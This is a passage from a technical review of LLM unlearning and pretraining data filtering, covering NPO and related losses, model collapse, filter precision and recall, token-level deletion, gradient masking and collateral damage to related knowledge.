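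NPO's weight has two limits. It applies to the whole text, so NPO still pushes hardest on the least likely tokens within an answer, as ascent does. It also compares the model with its earlier version, so a text that was improbable from the start gets the full penalty at first. Unlikelihood would barely penalize such a text, because its push depends on each token's current probability.

For logistic regression with two labels, Zhang and colleagues also prove that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps t under ascent, but only like log t under NPO. The proof assumes that the forget examples are nearly orthogonal and no more numerous than the parameters. Growth is slower under NPO because its updates shrink exponentially as the logit falls. If the logit has fallen by s so far, the next step adds roughly e^(−βs) to the fall, so the total grows like log(1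 + βt)/β. With β = 1, going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the distance by a thousand under ascent and doubles it under NPO.

The theorem guarantees slower divergence rather than convergence, so NPO has no natural stopping point either. The distance in the theorem is how far the logits on the forgotten examples move, which doesn't directly measure harm to other inputs. The theorem also doesn't cover language models, so the case for using NPO on them depends on experiments.

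### How much NPO could forget

On TOFU, only the NPO methods reached a forget quality of 0.05 when forgetting 5 percent of the authors. At 10 percent, only NPO combined with an ordinary loss on the retain set reached 0.05 while largely preserving utility. This combination also succeeded at 20 and 30 percent, where every other method failed. At 50 percent, its forget quality was only about 0.001 until Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss to 5. With that weight at 50 percent, and a weight of 12 at 90 percent, its forget quality exceeded 0.05 and its utility stayed above 0.55.

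The retain loss improved forgetting as well as utility, up to a point. In the 10 percent task, forget quality rose as the retain loss's weight increased from 0 to 2, then fell when the weight increased to 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. Consistent with this, the combined method answered questions about forgotten authors with fluent, false sentences in the same style as the originals, which is close to what a retrained model does.

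Later results are less favorable. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, repeated the 1 percent task with Llama-2-7B. None of the methods they tested reached 0.05, and NPO with a retain loss scored 0.003, lower than the 0.007 of plain ascent. Zhang and colleagues had found near-perfect forgetting by NPO on this task, but they reported each method at its best epoch, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a ranking that reverses between two studies is weak support for choosing one loss over another.

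A model can still collapse when the loss is bounded. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) tested a variant of NPO that also trains against small worst-case changes to the parameters, to make relearning harder. On a benchmark of memorized books, performance on the retain set fell to nearly zero with both this variant and gradient ascent.

NPO can also leave damage that is hard to notice in fluent answers. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, measured the probability of words from the TOFU forget set in unrelated Wikipedia text. The NPO model gave these words a probability 0.12 lower on average than a model that had never trained on the forget set, and some fell from nearly 1 to 0. In multiple-choice questions about the forgotten authors, the NPO model often gave the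 correct answer the lowest probability, which a model that had never learned the fact would not be expected to do. Someone could therefore recover a "forgotten" fact by choosing the least likely option.

### Supplying something to learn

NPO makes the penalty fade but doesn't specify what the model should output instead. Pang and colleagues specify a replacement using a method based on label smoothing, an older technique that moves part of a training target from the correct label to the others. They match each forget-set example with several "normal" ones, either similar examples from the retain set or safe text written by another model. A smoothing rate s sets the weights. In a group of K examples, the forget example gets a weight of −(1 − s(K − 1)/K) and each normal example gets −s/K.

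A negative rate therefore trains the model on the normal examples. With K = 4 and s = −0.4, the forget example has a weight of −1.3 and each of the three normal examples has a weight of +0.1. This is similar to gradient difference, except that the retain examples are chosen to resemble the text being penalized. A positive rate penalizes the normal examples too, and a rate of zero gives plain ascent.

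In the TOFU test, smoothing raised forget quality from 0.05 to as much as 0.40 in OPT-2.7B and to 0.10 in Phi-1.5, with the best values at negative smoothing rates. In Llama-2-7B, it did not improve forget quality and raised utility by less than 0.01. The best setting for OPT also had slightly lower utility than plain ascent. Pang and colleagues compared nine smoothing rates with a single version of ascent, which gave smoothing more chances to score well. Smoothing may help in some models, but these results don't establish that it prevents collapse.

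Scholten and colleagues do without a penalty altogether. Their method, partial model collapse, takes its name from a different use of the word: a model trained again and again on its own output gradually loses variety. They cause this deliberately, but only for questions about the forget set. For each such question, the procedure is:

1. Sample several answers from the current model.
2. Score each answer by how little it overlaps with the original model's answer.
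3. Pick one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked.
4. Train on it with the ordinary loss, alongside a loss on the retain set, and repeat with new samples.

Every update raises the probability of an answer the model could already produce, so no update makes an improbable token even less likely. Scholten and colleagues prove that the score converges to its maximum if the original model gives some probability to a top-scoring answer and there are no sampling or approximation errors, though real training runs always have some such error.

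The method balanced forgetting and utility better than ascent, gradient difference and NPO when Phi-1.5 and Llama-3.2-3B were trained to forget 10 percent of TOFU, with a budget of 100 settings per method. Yet some of its answers were still gibberish, and others were inventions or statements that no information was available. This happened because the score rewards any answer that differs from the original, and gibberish differs completely. Avoiding a negative gradient therefore doesn't ensure readable text unless the target also favors it, as the fixed refusal used by Yao and colleagues does.

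### A shift shared by every position

Squeezing shifts probability to tokens that were already likely, but some collapsed models repeat a token that was almost impossible before training. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism for this in preference training. At each position, a language model computes a vector h, the final hidden state. The output layer has a vector wⱼ for each token j and computes that token's logit as wⱼ·h. If training adds the same vector b to h at every position, token j's logit changes by wⱼ·b regardless of context. If b raises one token's logit enough more than the others', that token becomes the most likely one at every position.

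Such a shift barely affects a loss that compares two answers, because it changes both scores by almost the same amount. In four collapsing models, adding the learned shift to the original model lowered the average log-probability per token of both preferred and rejected answers by 15 to 65, but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to rank sets of four answers about driving. The model put the best answer first in 99.5 percent of 600 unseen sets. Yet 96 percent of its written samples had degenerated, nearly all into repetition of the fragment "textt". Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed in a similar way, though some took up to six times as much training to do so.

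Two interventions support the view that the learned shift causes the collapse. Adding the shift to an untrained copy reproduced the collapse, while adding random shifts of the same length did not. In the collapsed model, subtracting half of the shift's effect on the logits reduced degenerate samples from 100 percent to none on 60 new prompts.

The size of the shift depends on when the loss stops pushing the two answers apart. The table compares three losses on the same preference data. SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages the score over tokens and uses no reference model. Its results come from training all parameters, while the results for the other two losses come from training small added adapters.

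| Loss on Llama-2-7B | Gap per token at which the push fades | Degenerate samples, usual training | Degenerate samples, three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 99% | 99% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% | 80% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 3% | 1% |

The gap is measured in units of log-probability. A reference model did not protect the ranking loss, so DPO seems to be safe because its gap is small. Li and colleagues did not test NPO, but its formula allows a rough comparison. With β = 0.1, NPO's weight on a text falls to about 1 percent once the text has lost 50 units in total. That is about 0.3 per token for a 182-token answer, similar to DPO's gap, but 2.5 per token for a 20-token answer, similar to SimPO's. If the same mechanism applies to penalties without preferred answers, NPO would be less safe on short texts unless the developer raises β.

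### Telling forgetting from breakdown

A collapsed model scores very well on any test that rewards high loss or low accuracy on the forget set. *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (2024) gives an extreme example from image classification. Setting the bias of one class to minus infinity reduces accuracy on that class to zero, although the network still contains everything it learned about the class.

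The simplest safeguard is to read the model's answers to both harmful and harmless prompts. Counting repeated word sequences makes it possible to check thousands of samples, but it misses some damage. In one SimPO run by Li and colleagues, none of the samples counted as degenerate, yet two automatic judges preferred the starting model's answers on about two thirds of prompts. The starting model's average loss on the trained model's samples had risen to 3.86 per token, from 1.35 after a third as much training. An unusually high loss can indicate strings of unrelated words.

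A high loss on the forget set should be checked, because a few nearly impossible tokens can produce it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, recalibrate the logits before measuring the loss. They freeze the model and train one number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which they add to that token's logit in every context. The training minimizes the loss on the forget set plus 100 times the loss on the retain set, so the correction can't lower the forget-set loss by greatly raising the retain-set loss. The correction can undo a blanket suppression of certain words but can't supply knowledge of when to use them, so if the loss remains high afterward, blanket suppression is not the explanation. The researchers also examined the loss token by token and found that it had risen across biology text in general, not only on a few outliers.

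Recalibration would not detect damage that varies with the context. Detecting it calls for a comparison with text nobody tried to remove. *Confess What You Know* (2026), which used ascent to remove some of the facts a model had memorized about a person, makes this comparison by subtracting the general decline in ability from the rise in loss on the forget set. The loss on the person's other facts also rose, but no faster than the loss on the retain set, so the rise is not evidence of wider forgetting.

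*Compared to What?* (2026) adds reference models that never learned the facts, and treats a test of removal as reliable only if it distinguishes these models from ones that learned the facts and then had them suppressed. It repeats each comparison on invented entities that no model was taught about, since any change there must come from general damage. Checking for general damage also matters in relearning tests, where a collapsed model can seem resistant because it has to learn to write again.

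## How documents and tokens are deleted, and what filters miss

Deletion avoids squeezing, but it requires finding the harmful text in a corpus too large for people to read. Developers use an automatic classifier for this, and its mistakes determine how much harmful text stays in the training data and how much harmless text is removed.

### Building a filter

Building a filter starts with a written definition of what to remove. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology, as a safe stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge while keeping related knowledge. They counted symptoms, treatments, virology and neurology as medicine, but not epidemiology, psychiatry or childcare. This boundary mostly follows the topics of the medical exams they later used to test the model.

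The next step is to label a sample of text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They had no labeled documents for testing their classifiers, so they generated some. The company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions to produce harmless documents, and a version trained only to be helpful answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones.

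Chen and colleagues then compared several kinds of classifier. The one that needed the least compute measured how densely a document mentioned names from a list of hazardous items. Another used two language models, one of them specialized in harmful text, and flagged a document if the specialized model predicted it much better than the other did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about harmful content, did best on the synthetic documents, but running it over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labeled examples, did nearly as well, so they used it to scan the corpus.

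The classifier scores each document, and the developer removes every document above a chosen threshold. To replace the lost text, Korbak and colleagues repeated the remaining documents, while Chen and colleagues drew extra documents from a larger pool. Drawing extra documents avoids showing the model the same text more often, but it requires spare text of similar quality. With either method, the filtered model trains on more harmless text than the unfiltered baseline, so a difference between the two models reflects both the removal and the replacement.

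### Precision, recall and rare targets

Recall is the share of the harmful text that a filter removes. Precision is the share of the removed text that is harmful. Suppose a corpus has a million documents of equal length, of which 10,000 are harmful. The table shows a hypothetical classifier at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful removed | Harmful kept | Harmless lost | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
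| High | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,980 | 80% | 80% |
| Middle | 9,500 | 500 | 19,800 | 95% | 32% |
| Low | 9,900 | 100 | 99,000 | 99% | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes 1,500 more harmful documents, along with about 12 harmless ones for each. Lowering it again, from middle to low, removes only 400 more harmful documents, along with 198 harmless ones for each.

Precision is poor at the lower thresholds because harmful documents are rare. At the middle threshold, the classifier misses 5 percent of the harmful documents and flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. On a test sample with equal numbers of each, its precision would be 98 percent. In the corpus, however, it flags about twice as many harmless documents as there are harmful ones, so precision falls to 32 percent.

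The usual summary of a classifier's performance is the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

At the middle threshold, F1 is 0.96 on the balanced sample and 0.48 on the corpus. The high threshold gives the highest F1 on the corpus, 0.80, but leaves 2,000 harmful documents in it. F1 treats keeping a harmful document and losing a harmless one as equally bad. A developer who is worried about weapons might accept losing far more than one harmless document for each additional harmful one removed.

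Real filters involve the same trade-off. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposed a classifier for hazardous biology text. According to Shilov and colleagues, it had a precision of 44 percent at a recall of 98 percent, and led to the removal of over 8 percent of the training data. If that precision held across the corpus, more than half of the removed text was harmless.

A good F1 score does not guarantee a good filter either. In the Anthropic experiment, the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Yet a model pretrained on data from a two-step filter that combined the two did slightly better on hazardous questions than one pretrained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones they had used to compare the classifiers.

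The small classifier worked better alone. At the chosen threshold, the pretrained model's accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on tests of harmless ability. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's 8.7-point advantage over chance. Because that advantage was small, the result is weak evidence of how the filter would affect a model that knows the subject well.

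### Deleting tokens within documents

Deleting whole documents to remove a subject also removes unrelated text and can leave some of the subject behind. Rathi and Radford trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23 percent of all documents contained no medical tokens, so most of the documents that the filter kept contained some. A model can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

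Deleting single tokens requires a label for each one. Rathi and Radford produced these labels with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activations into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones, and 600 of those passed a quality check. A token counted as medical if at least two of these 600 features responded to it unusually strongly. Its neighbors also counted if any medical feature was active on them, so the label could cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

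This procedure takes too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so Rathi and Radford used its labels to train a classifier that needs less. The classifier uses two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because the meaning of a word like "virus" in medicine or computing can depend on the words on both sides. It reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages, compared with 0.81 for a classifier built on a larger general-purpose model. When Rathi and Radford set several classifiers to remove exactly 20 percent of tokens, the more accurate ones filtered better. Unlike the Anthropic comparison, this one tested the classifiers on the kind of text they would later filter.

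Once a classifier flags a token, there are two ways to delete it. Suppose it flags the drug's name in "She took amoxicillin and went back to work". With loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict "amoxicillin", but the word stays in the input it uses to predict what follows. The gradients from those later predictions pass back through the word's internal representation, so the model can still learn something about it. Replacement swaps the word for a placeholder token, which prevents the model from learning about it in this way but makes the remaining text less coherent.

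Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured their loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers from other fields. For 521-million-parameter models, they also varied the threshold so that the filter removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. When token filtering and document filtering led to the same loss on medical papers, token filtering led to a lower loss on biology papers.

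Compute slowdown measures a filter's strength. It is the compute spent on the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical papers. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token replacement. Compute in this series grows roughly with the square of model size, because larger models also train on proportionally more text. The document-filtered model therefore predicted medical papers about as well as an ordinary 330-million-parameter model, and the token-filtered model about as well as an ordinary 22-million-parameter one. No model in the series was that small, so the 7,000 figure is less certain than the finding that the slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter.

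Masking acts directly on the loss at medical tokens, so measuring loss favors it. For this reason, Rathi and Radford also had the largest models answer questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to random guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine. On health questions that people commonly search for, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the token-filtered models' answers to be 10 to 20 times less correct than the baseline's.

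Many of these answers were fluent but absurd. One model wrote that bullying, peer pressure and social media cause botulism. Another wrote "cell division" repeatedly in reply to the same question. Deletion can therefore cause repetitive output too, though in this case only on the missing subject. The filtered models did almost as well as the baseline on general instructions.

### Fine-tuning and refusals after deletion

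Rathi and Radford next fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until each matched the unfiltered baseline. The model treated with RMU needed the fewest tokens. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many, the model trained with loss masking 3 times as many, and the model trained with replacement 13 times as many. The RMU model had started with a loss of 10.73 on medical text, three times the replacement model's, but this dropped steeply within a few steps. A high loss right after treatment is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

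A developer may also want the model to decline questions about the deleted subject, which could be difficult if the model doesn't recognize them. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new questions, the model trained with replacement refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the baseline. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

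They suggest that the token-filtered models only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This fits their finding that these models could recognize medical text in general but were much worse than the baseline at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who deleted several subjects might therefore struggle to train a different response to each. The explanation wouldn't apply to toxic speech, since most words in an insult also occur in harmless text.

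### When the labels are wrong

The best classifier in this study disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11 percent of tokens. To test how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions and trained new models of up to 521 million parameters. Flipping 5 percent of the decisions, for example, raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 percent. Small increases like this weakened the filter considerably, but further increases mattered less once the error rate was high.

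A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for deletion. The filter then removes nearly all of the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a large enough model may still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In the experiments, lower thresholds brought models closer to this result as they grew, but also made them worse at everything else. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it began after 40 percent of training.

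Coarse labels harmed the filters less than wrong labels did. When Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers by giving each token the label of its whole sentence or document, the resulting filters were only slightly weaker. Unlike document classifiers, token classifiers could also learn from the mistaken labels of a much weaker classifier and become more accurate than it was.

Random flips only roughly imitate real errors. A real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text each time, so one part of a dangerous subject could survive filtering almost complete. A filter may also miss influential text that doesn't look like the target. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to find medical knowledge, which is not quite the same as finding the text that most improves a model's medical ability. No filter can stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt, a weakness that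 O'Brien and colleagues demonstrated in filtered models.

### Confining the unwanted subject to a few parameters

Instead of trying to make the labels perfect, Shilov and colleagues tried to limit the harm that wrong labels do. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In their main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. A classifier sorts the training text into three groups, and the training step depends on the group:

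1. For text labeled as unwanted, the whole model makes the prediction, but the gradient changes only the reserved parameters.
2. For text confidently labeled as harmless, the reserved parameters are zero during the prediction, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. All other text trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. On the scale of weights, a text in the first group gets +1 for the reserved parameters and 0 for all the others. The method is a form of gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a general way to control which parameters each text can change. Their original version blocked gradients as they passed through the network's activations. This also altered the updates to parameters that were supposed to learn normally and let unwanted text change some parameters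 that weren't reserved.

Unwanted text that the classifier misses falls into the third group, so training on it can change any parameter. The hope is that the reserved parameters, which already help to predict this kind of text, will absorb most of the effect. With a filter, the model learns in full from every missed document and has no reserved parameters to absorb the effect.

Shilov and colleagues first tested gradient masking on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabeled. Even when only 1 percent of it was unlabeled, gradient masking removed more Spanish than filtering did at any given level of English. However, the masked model learned English more slowly, and finished at about the level the filtered model had reached after 80 percent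 of its training.

To measure how much Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. When 20 percent of the Spanish was unlabeled, the masked model trained normally on 144 million Spanish tokens. After the researchers zeroed the reserved parameters, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 percent as many. The leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

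They also looked at which parameters unlabeled text would change. Relative to their size, the reserved parameters received much larger gradients from Spanish text than from English, which supports the idea of absorption. But the other parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked. Two languages are also unusually easy to separate because they share few words.

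Shilov and colleagues ran a harder test on Wikipedia, training models of 254 million parameters with biology as the unwanted subject. They used Wikipedia's own automatic topic labels, which leave some biology in articles about other subjects. They compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Gradient masking produced the highest loss on biology. It preserved more knowledge of the related subjects than the strict filter but less than the weak one. On general topics, it worsened performance by as much as losing about 6 percent of the training compute would.

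They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered baseline. An RMU-treated model needed 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the strictly filtered and gradient-masked models 92 million each. The original training corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens, so relearning took about two thirds of that amount after gradient masking and less than a tenth after RMU.

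Part of this resistance could have come from the masked model's slightly weaker general ability. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered models stopped early, when their loss on general topics was similar to the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model relearned biology about as slowly as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that gradient masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

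The comparison with RMU also depends on the set-up. The weak document filter withstood 6.5 times as much fine-tuning as RMU here, but Rathi and Radford's document filter withstood only 1.5 times as much. The two experiments differed in subject, corpus and model size, so neither ratio should be assumed to hold elsewhere.

In principle, one training run could also provide two models, a full version for trusted users and a restricted version with the reserved parameters set to zero. This did not work with the settings that removed biology best, because even the full version had learned little biology. With looser masking, the full version reached the biology loss that the baseline would reach with 30 percent less compute. The figure was 88 percent for the restricted version and 95 percent for the weak filter.

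In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed this idea further. Their method adds a separate module to the network for each of several subjects, and a developer can switch each module on or off after training. They tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With accurate labels, it removed these subjects about as well as filtering did.

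They then hid the labels of half the training data and measured how much of its training the unfiltered baseline needed to match each method's loss on the removed subjects. A lower percentage means better removal. The baseline needed 85 percent to match filtering and 60 percent to match the modules, so the modules removed more but still left a good deal of the knowledge in place. As in the Spanish experiment, the missing labels were random. Roland and colleagues leave errors that depend on the text's content to future work.

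### Whether larger models need better filters

A filter that catches a fixed share of harmful text misses more of it as the corpus grows. Shilov and colleagues argue that this makes filtering less reliable for larger models, and cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious documents in the training data. In that research, the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and their training data grew. But attackers design these documents to influence a model, unlike most of the harmful text that a filter misses.

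In experiments on ordinary text so far, by contrast, filters have become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford found this up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion. Both measured effectiveness relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, and the larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filters miss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the question as unresolved. It also expresses doubt that filters can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computer systems.

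### What developers disclose

Several developers say they filter their pretraining data for safety, but they give few details. OpenAI writes in the model card for gpt-oss, its 2025 models with downloadable weights, that it reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets. If the cuts were random, this was roughly like giving each text in those datasets a weight of 0.5. For GPT-5, OpenAI describes "rigorous filtering" and says it used safety classifiers against harmful or sensitive content, including sexual material involving minors.

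Anthropic has published more about its experiments than about its products. Even its CBRN study describes the model only as medium-sized and doesn't give the share of documents that the filter removed. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", in a sentence that doesn't specify what the classifiers detect. The two products have the same weights, so any hazardous knowledge in Mythos 5 is also in Fable 5. The difference in access comes from safeguards outside the weights, not from filtering. Fable 5, the one for general use, has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

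Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with one fixed set of abilities. Removable modules could change this, but the company had not used Roland and colleagues' modules in any production model and was not sure it ever would.

Some developers have not yet built filters for specific harms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data, and sexually explicit or similar content, but leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

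These statements omit the numbers needed to judge a filter, including its precision and recall on real pretraining text, the share of the corpus it removed, and what text replaced it. They also don't compare the finished model with an unfiltered baseline, which would require a second expensive training run. Without that baseline, a low score on hazardous questions could be due to the filter, later safety training, or a lack of ability. Training pairs of smaller models, as in Anthropic's experiment, would be a cheaper way to get evidence.

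The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering is effective against some unwanted abilities, but lists cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as obstacles. It also finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

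## Damage to nearby and general knowledge

Harmful and harmless texts share grammar, vocabulary and many facts, and a language model stores what it learns from both in the same parameters. Changing those parameters to remove what the model learned from one text therefore also changes its predictions on others. Gradients give a rough estimate of the size of this change.

### One step on a harmful text

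Let g_F be the gradient of the loss on a harmful text and g_H the gradient of the loss on a harmless one. If a step changes the parameters by a small amount δ, the loss on the harmless text changes by about g_H · δ. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. An ascent step on the harmful text has δ = +ηg_F, so

change in the harmless loss ≈ +η g_F · g_H.

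An ordinary training step on the harmful text changes the loss on harmless text by the same amount as a penalty step, but in the opposite direction. Deletion involves no step on the harmful text, so it doesn't change this loss.

When the inner product is positive, the model learns shared skills from the two texts. Deletion then forgoes a benefit of η g_F · g_H, while a penalty applied after training removes a benefit the model has already gained. During pretraining, a penalty that replaces the ordinary step does twice as much damage as deletion, relative to the unfiltered baseline.

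Deletion usually does less damage than this formula implies, because the developer trains on other text instead. If the replacement text has gradient g_N, the damage is η(g_F − g_N) · g_H, which is zero if the replacement teaches the harmless subject as well as the deleted text would have.

Suppose a model has only three parameters, with g_F = (2, 3, 0) and g_H = (2, 0, 1), so that only the first parameter affects the loss on both texts. With η = 0.01, an ascent step raises the harmful loss by 0.13 and the harmless loss by 0.04. Gradient surgery first subtracts from g_F its projection onto g_H, which leaves (0.4, 3, −0.8). A step in that direction raises the harmful loss by 0.098 and, to this approximation, leaves the harmless loss unchanged. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) tested this technique on image generators and found that it could still destroy wanted knowledge unless they tuned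 it carefully.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on all such remedies in *How Hard Can It Be?*. Let c be the cosine between the two gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. Their theorem implies that, for positive c, a small step that doesn't worsen the model's performance on the harmless text achieves at most √(1 − c²) times as much forgetting as a plain ascent step of the same length. The limit is 87 percent for c = 0.5, 44 percent for c = 0.9, and zero for c = 1.

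### Where the estimate fails

The estimate holds for one small step. Both gradients change after every step, so their inner product at the start is a poor predictor of the effect of a long run. The estimate also ignores curvature, whose effect grows with the square of the step size. If a model is at an exact minimum of its total loss, the summed gradients of the forget set and the retain set cancel, so the first small ascent step on the whole forget set would slightly lower the total loss on the retain set. Any overall damage in such a model has to come from curvature and later steps.

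The steps may not stay small under repeated ascent. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that the weights and gradients of a simple network can diverge when it trains by ascent on the ordinary loss. It also found that weights grew excessively when ascent was combined with a retain loss. Common optimizers also rescale the step for each parameter, so the actual change does not point exactly along g_F.

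*Confess What You Know* uses the inner product only to predict which texts a step will harm most, and recomputes it at every step. The experiment used a model that had learned ten facts about each of 20 invented authors from TOFU. One run of gradient ascent penalized five of the learned facts per author, and a second penalized the same five plus five the model had never seen.

After 60 steps, the probability of correct answers about other invented authors had fallen from 0.995 to 0.66 in the first run and to 0.41 in the second. Yet the second run caused hardly any more forgetting of the learned facts it targeted, which ended at a probability of 0.29, compared with 0.31 in the first run. The unseen facts had a much larger inner product with the retain set than the learned facts did. This must be partly because ascent starts with almost no gradient on memorized answers.

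The difference was smaller in the model's written answers. On questions about other authors, their word overlap with the correct answers was 0.64 after the first run and 0.61 after the second. Even so, a developer gains little by penalizing a hazardous document the model never learned, so it would be worth testing first whether the model has the knowledge.

### How far the damage spreads

If damage depends on shared gradients, it should be worst on subjects close to the forget set. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove this for linear regression with one forgotten example. The extra error on a retained example, compared with a retrained model, grows with the square of the inner product between the two examples' features. In a classifier of handwritten digits, gradient ascent on the nines did the most harm to the digits that the network represented most like a nine.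 *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that language models' answers also changed more on retained samples whose internal representations were closer to the forget set.

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the damage from unlearning dangerous biology spreads to related topics. The researchers extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions and found up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, ranked by similarity. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about 353,000 multiple-choice questions from these articles. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the questions before and after applying each of eight unlearning methods.

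All eight methods reduced accuracy most near the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered farther away. Gradient difference, which combines ascent with a retain loss, caused large losses at every distance. Earlier tests of the same models on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, had found little damage, but an average over many subjects can hide a large loss in the few related to the target.

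The models also did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same target topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying concepts. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, but the result suggests that a low WMDP score overstates how much a model has forgotten. These models may have lost harmless knowledge far from the target topics while keeping hazardous knowledge close to them.

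Deletion damages neighboring subjects too, as Rathi and Radford's medical filters did with biology.

### Ordinary words in unwanted documents

Some of the damage comes from penalizing words in the forget set that the model doesn't need to forget. A biography that a model should forget contains a name and a birthplace, but also many common phrases such as "was born in". In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) tested whether a penalty does less harm when it spares such words.

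They identified the ordinary words in two ways. In one, they asked ChatGPT to separate them from the unwanted ones. In the other, they hid each word in turn from DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, and counted the word as ordinary if DistilBERT guessed it.

On the TOFU task of forgetting 5 percent of the authors, NPO without a retain loss reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Restricting NPO to the unwanted words helped, but utility still fell by 74 percent. The loss on the ordinary words rose even though the penalty no longer included them, as one would expect from shared parameters.

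Zhou and colleagues then trained the model on the ordinary words with the usual loss, which slowed the decline. They also replaced NPO with a penalty on the unwanted token's logit alone. Lowering a single logit leaves the ratios between the other probabilities unchanged, so at that position it avoids the squeezing that ascent and NPO can cause. The complete method kept more than 85 percent of utility when forgetting 1 or 5 percent of the authors, and 70 percent when forgetting 10 percent.

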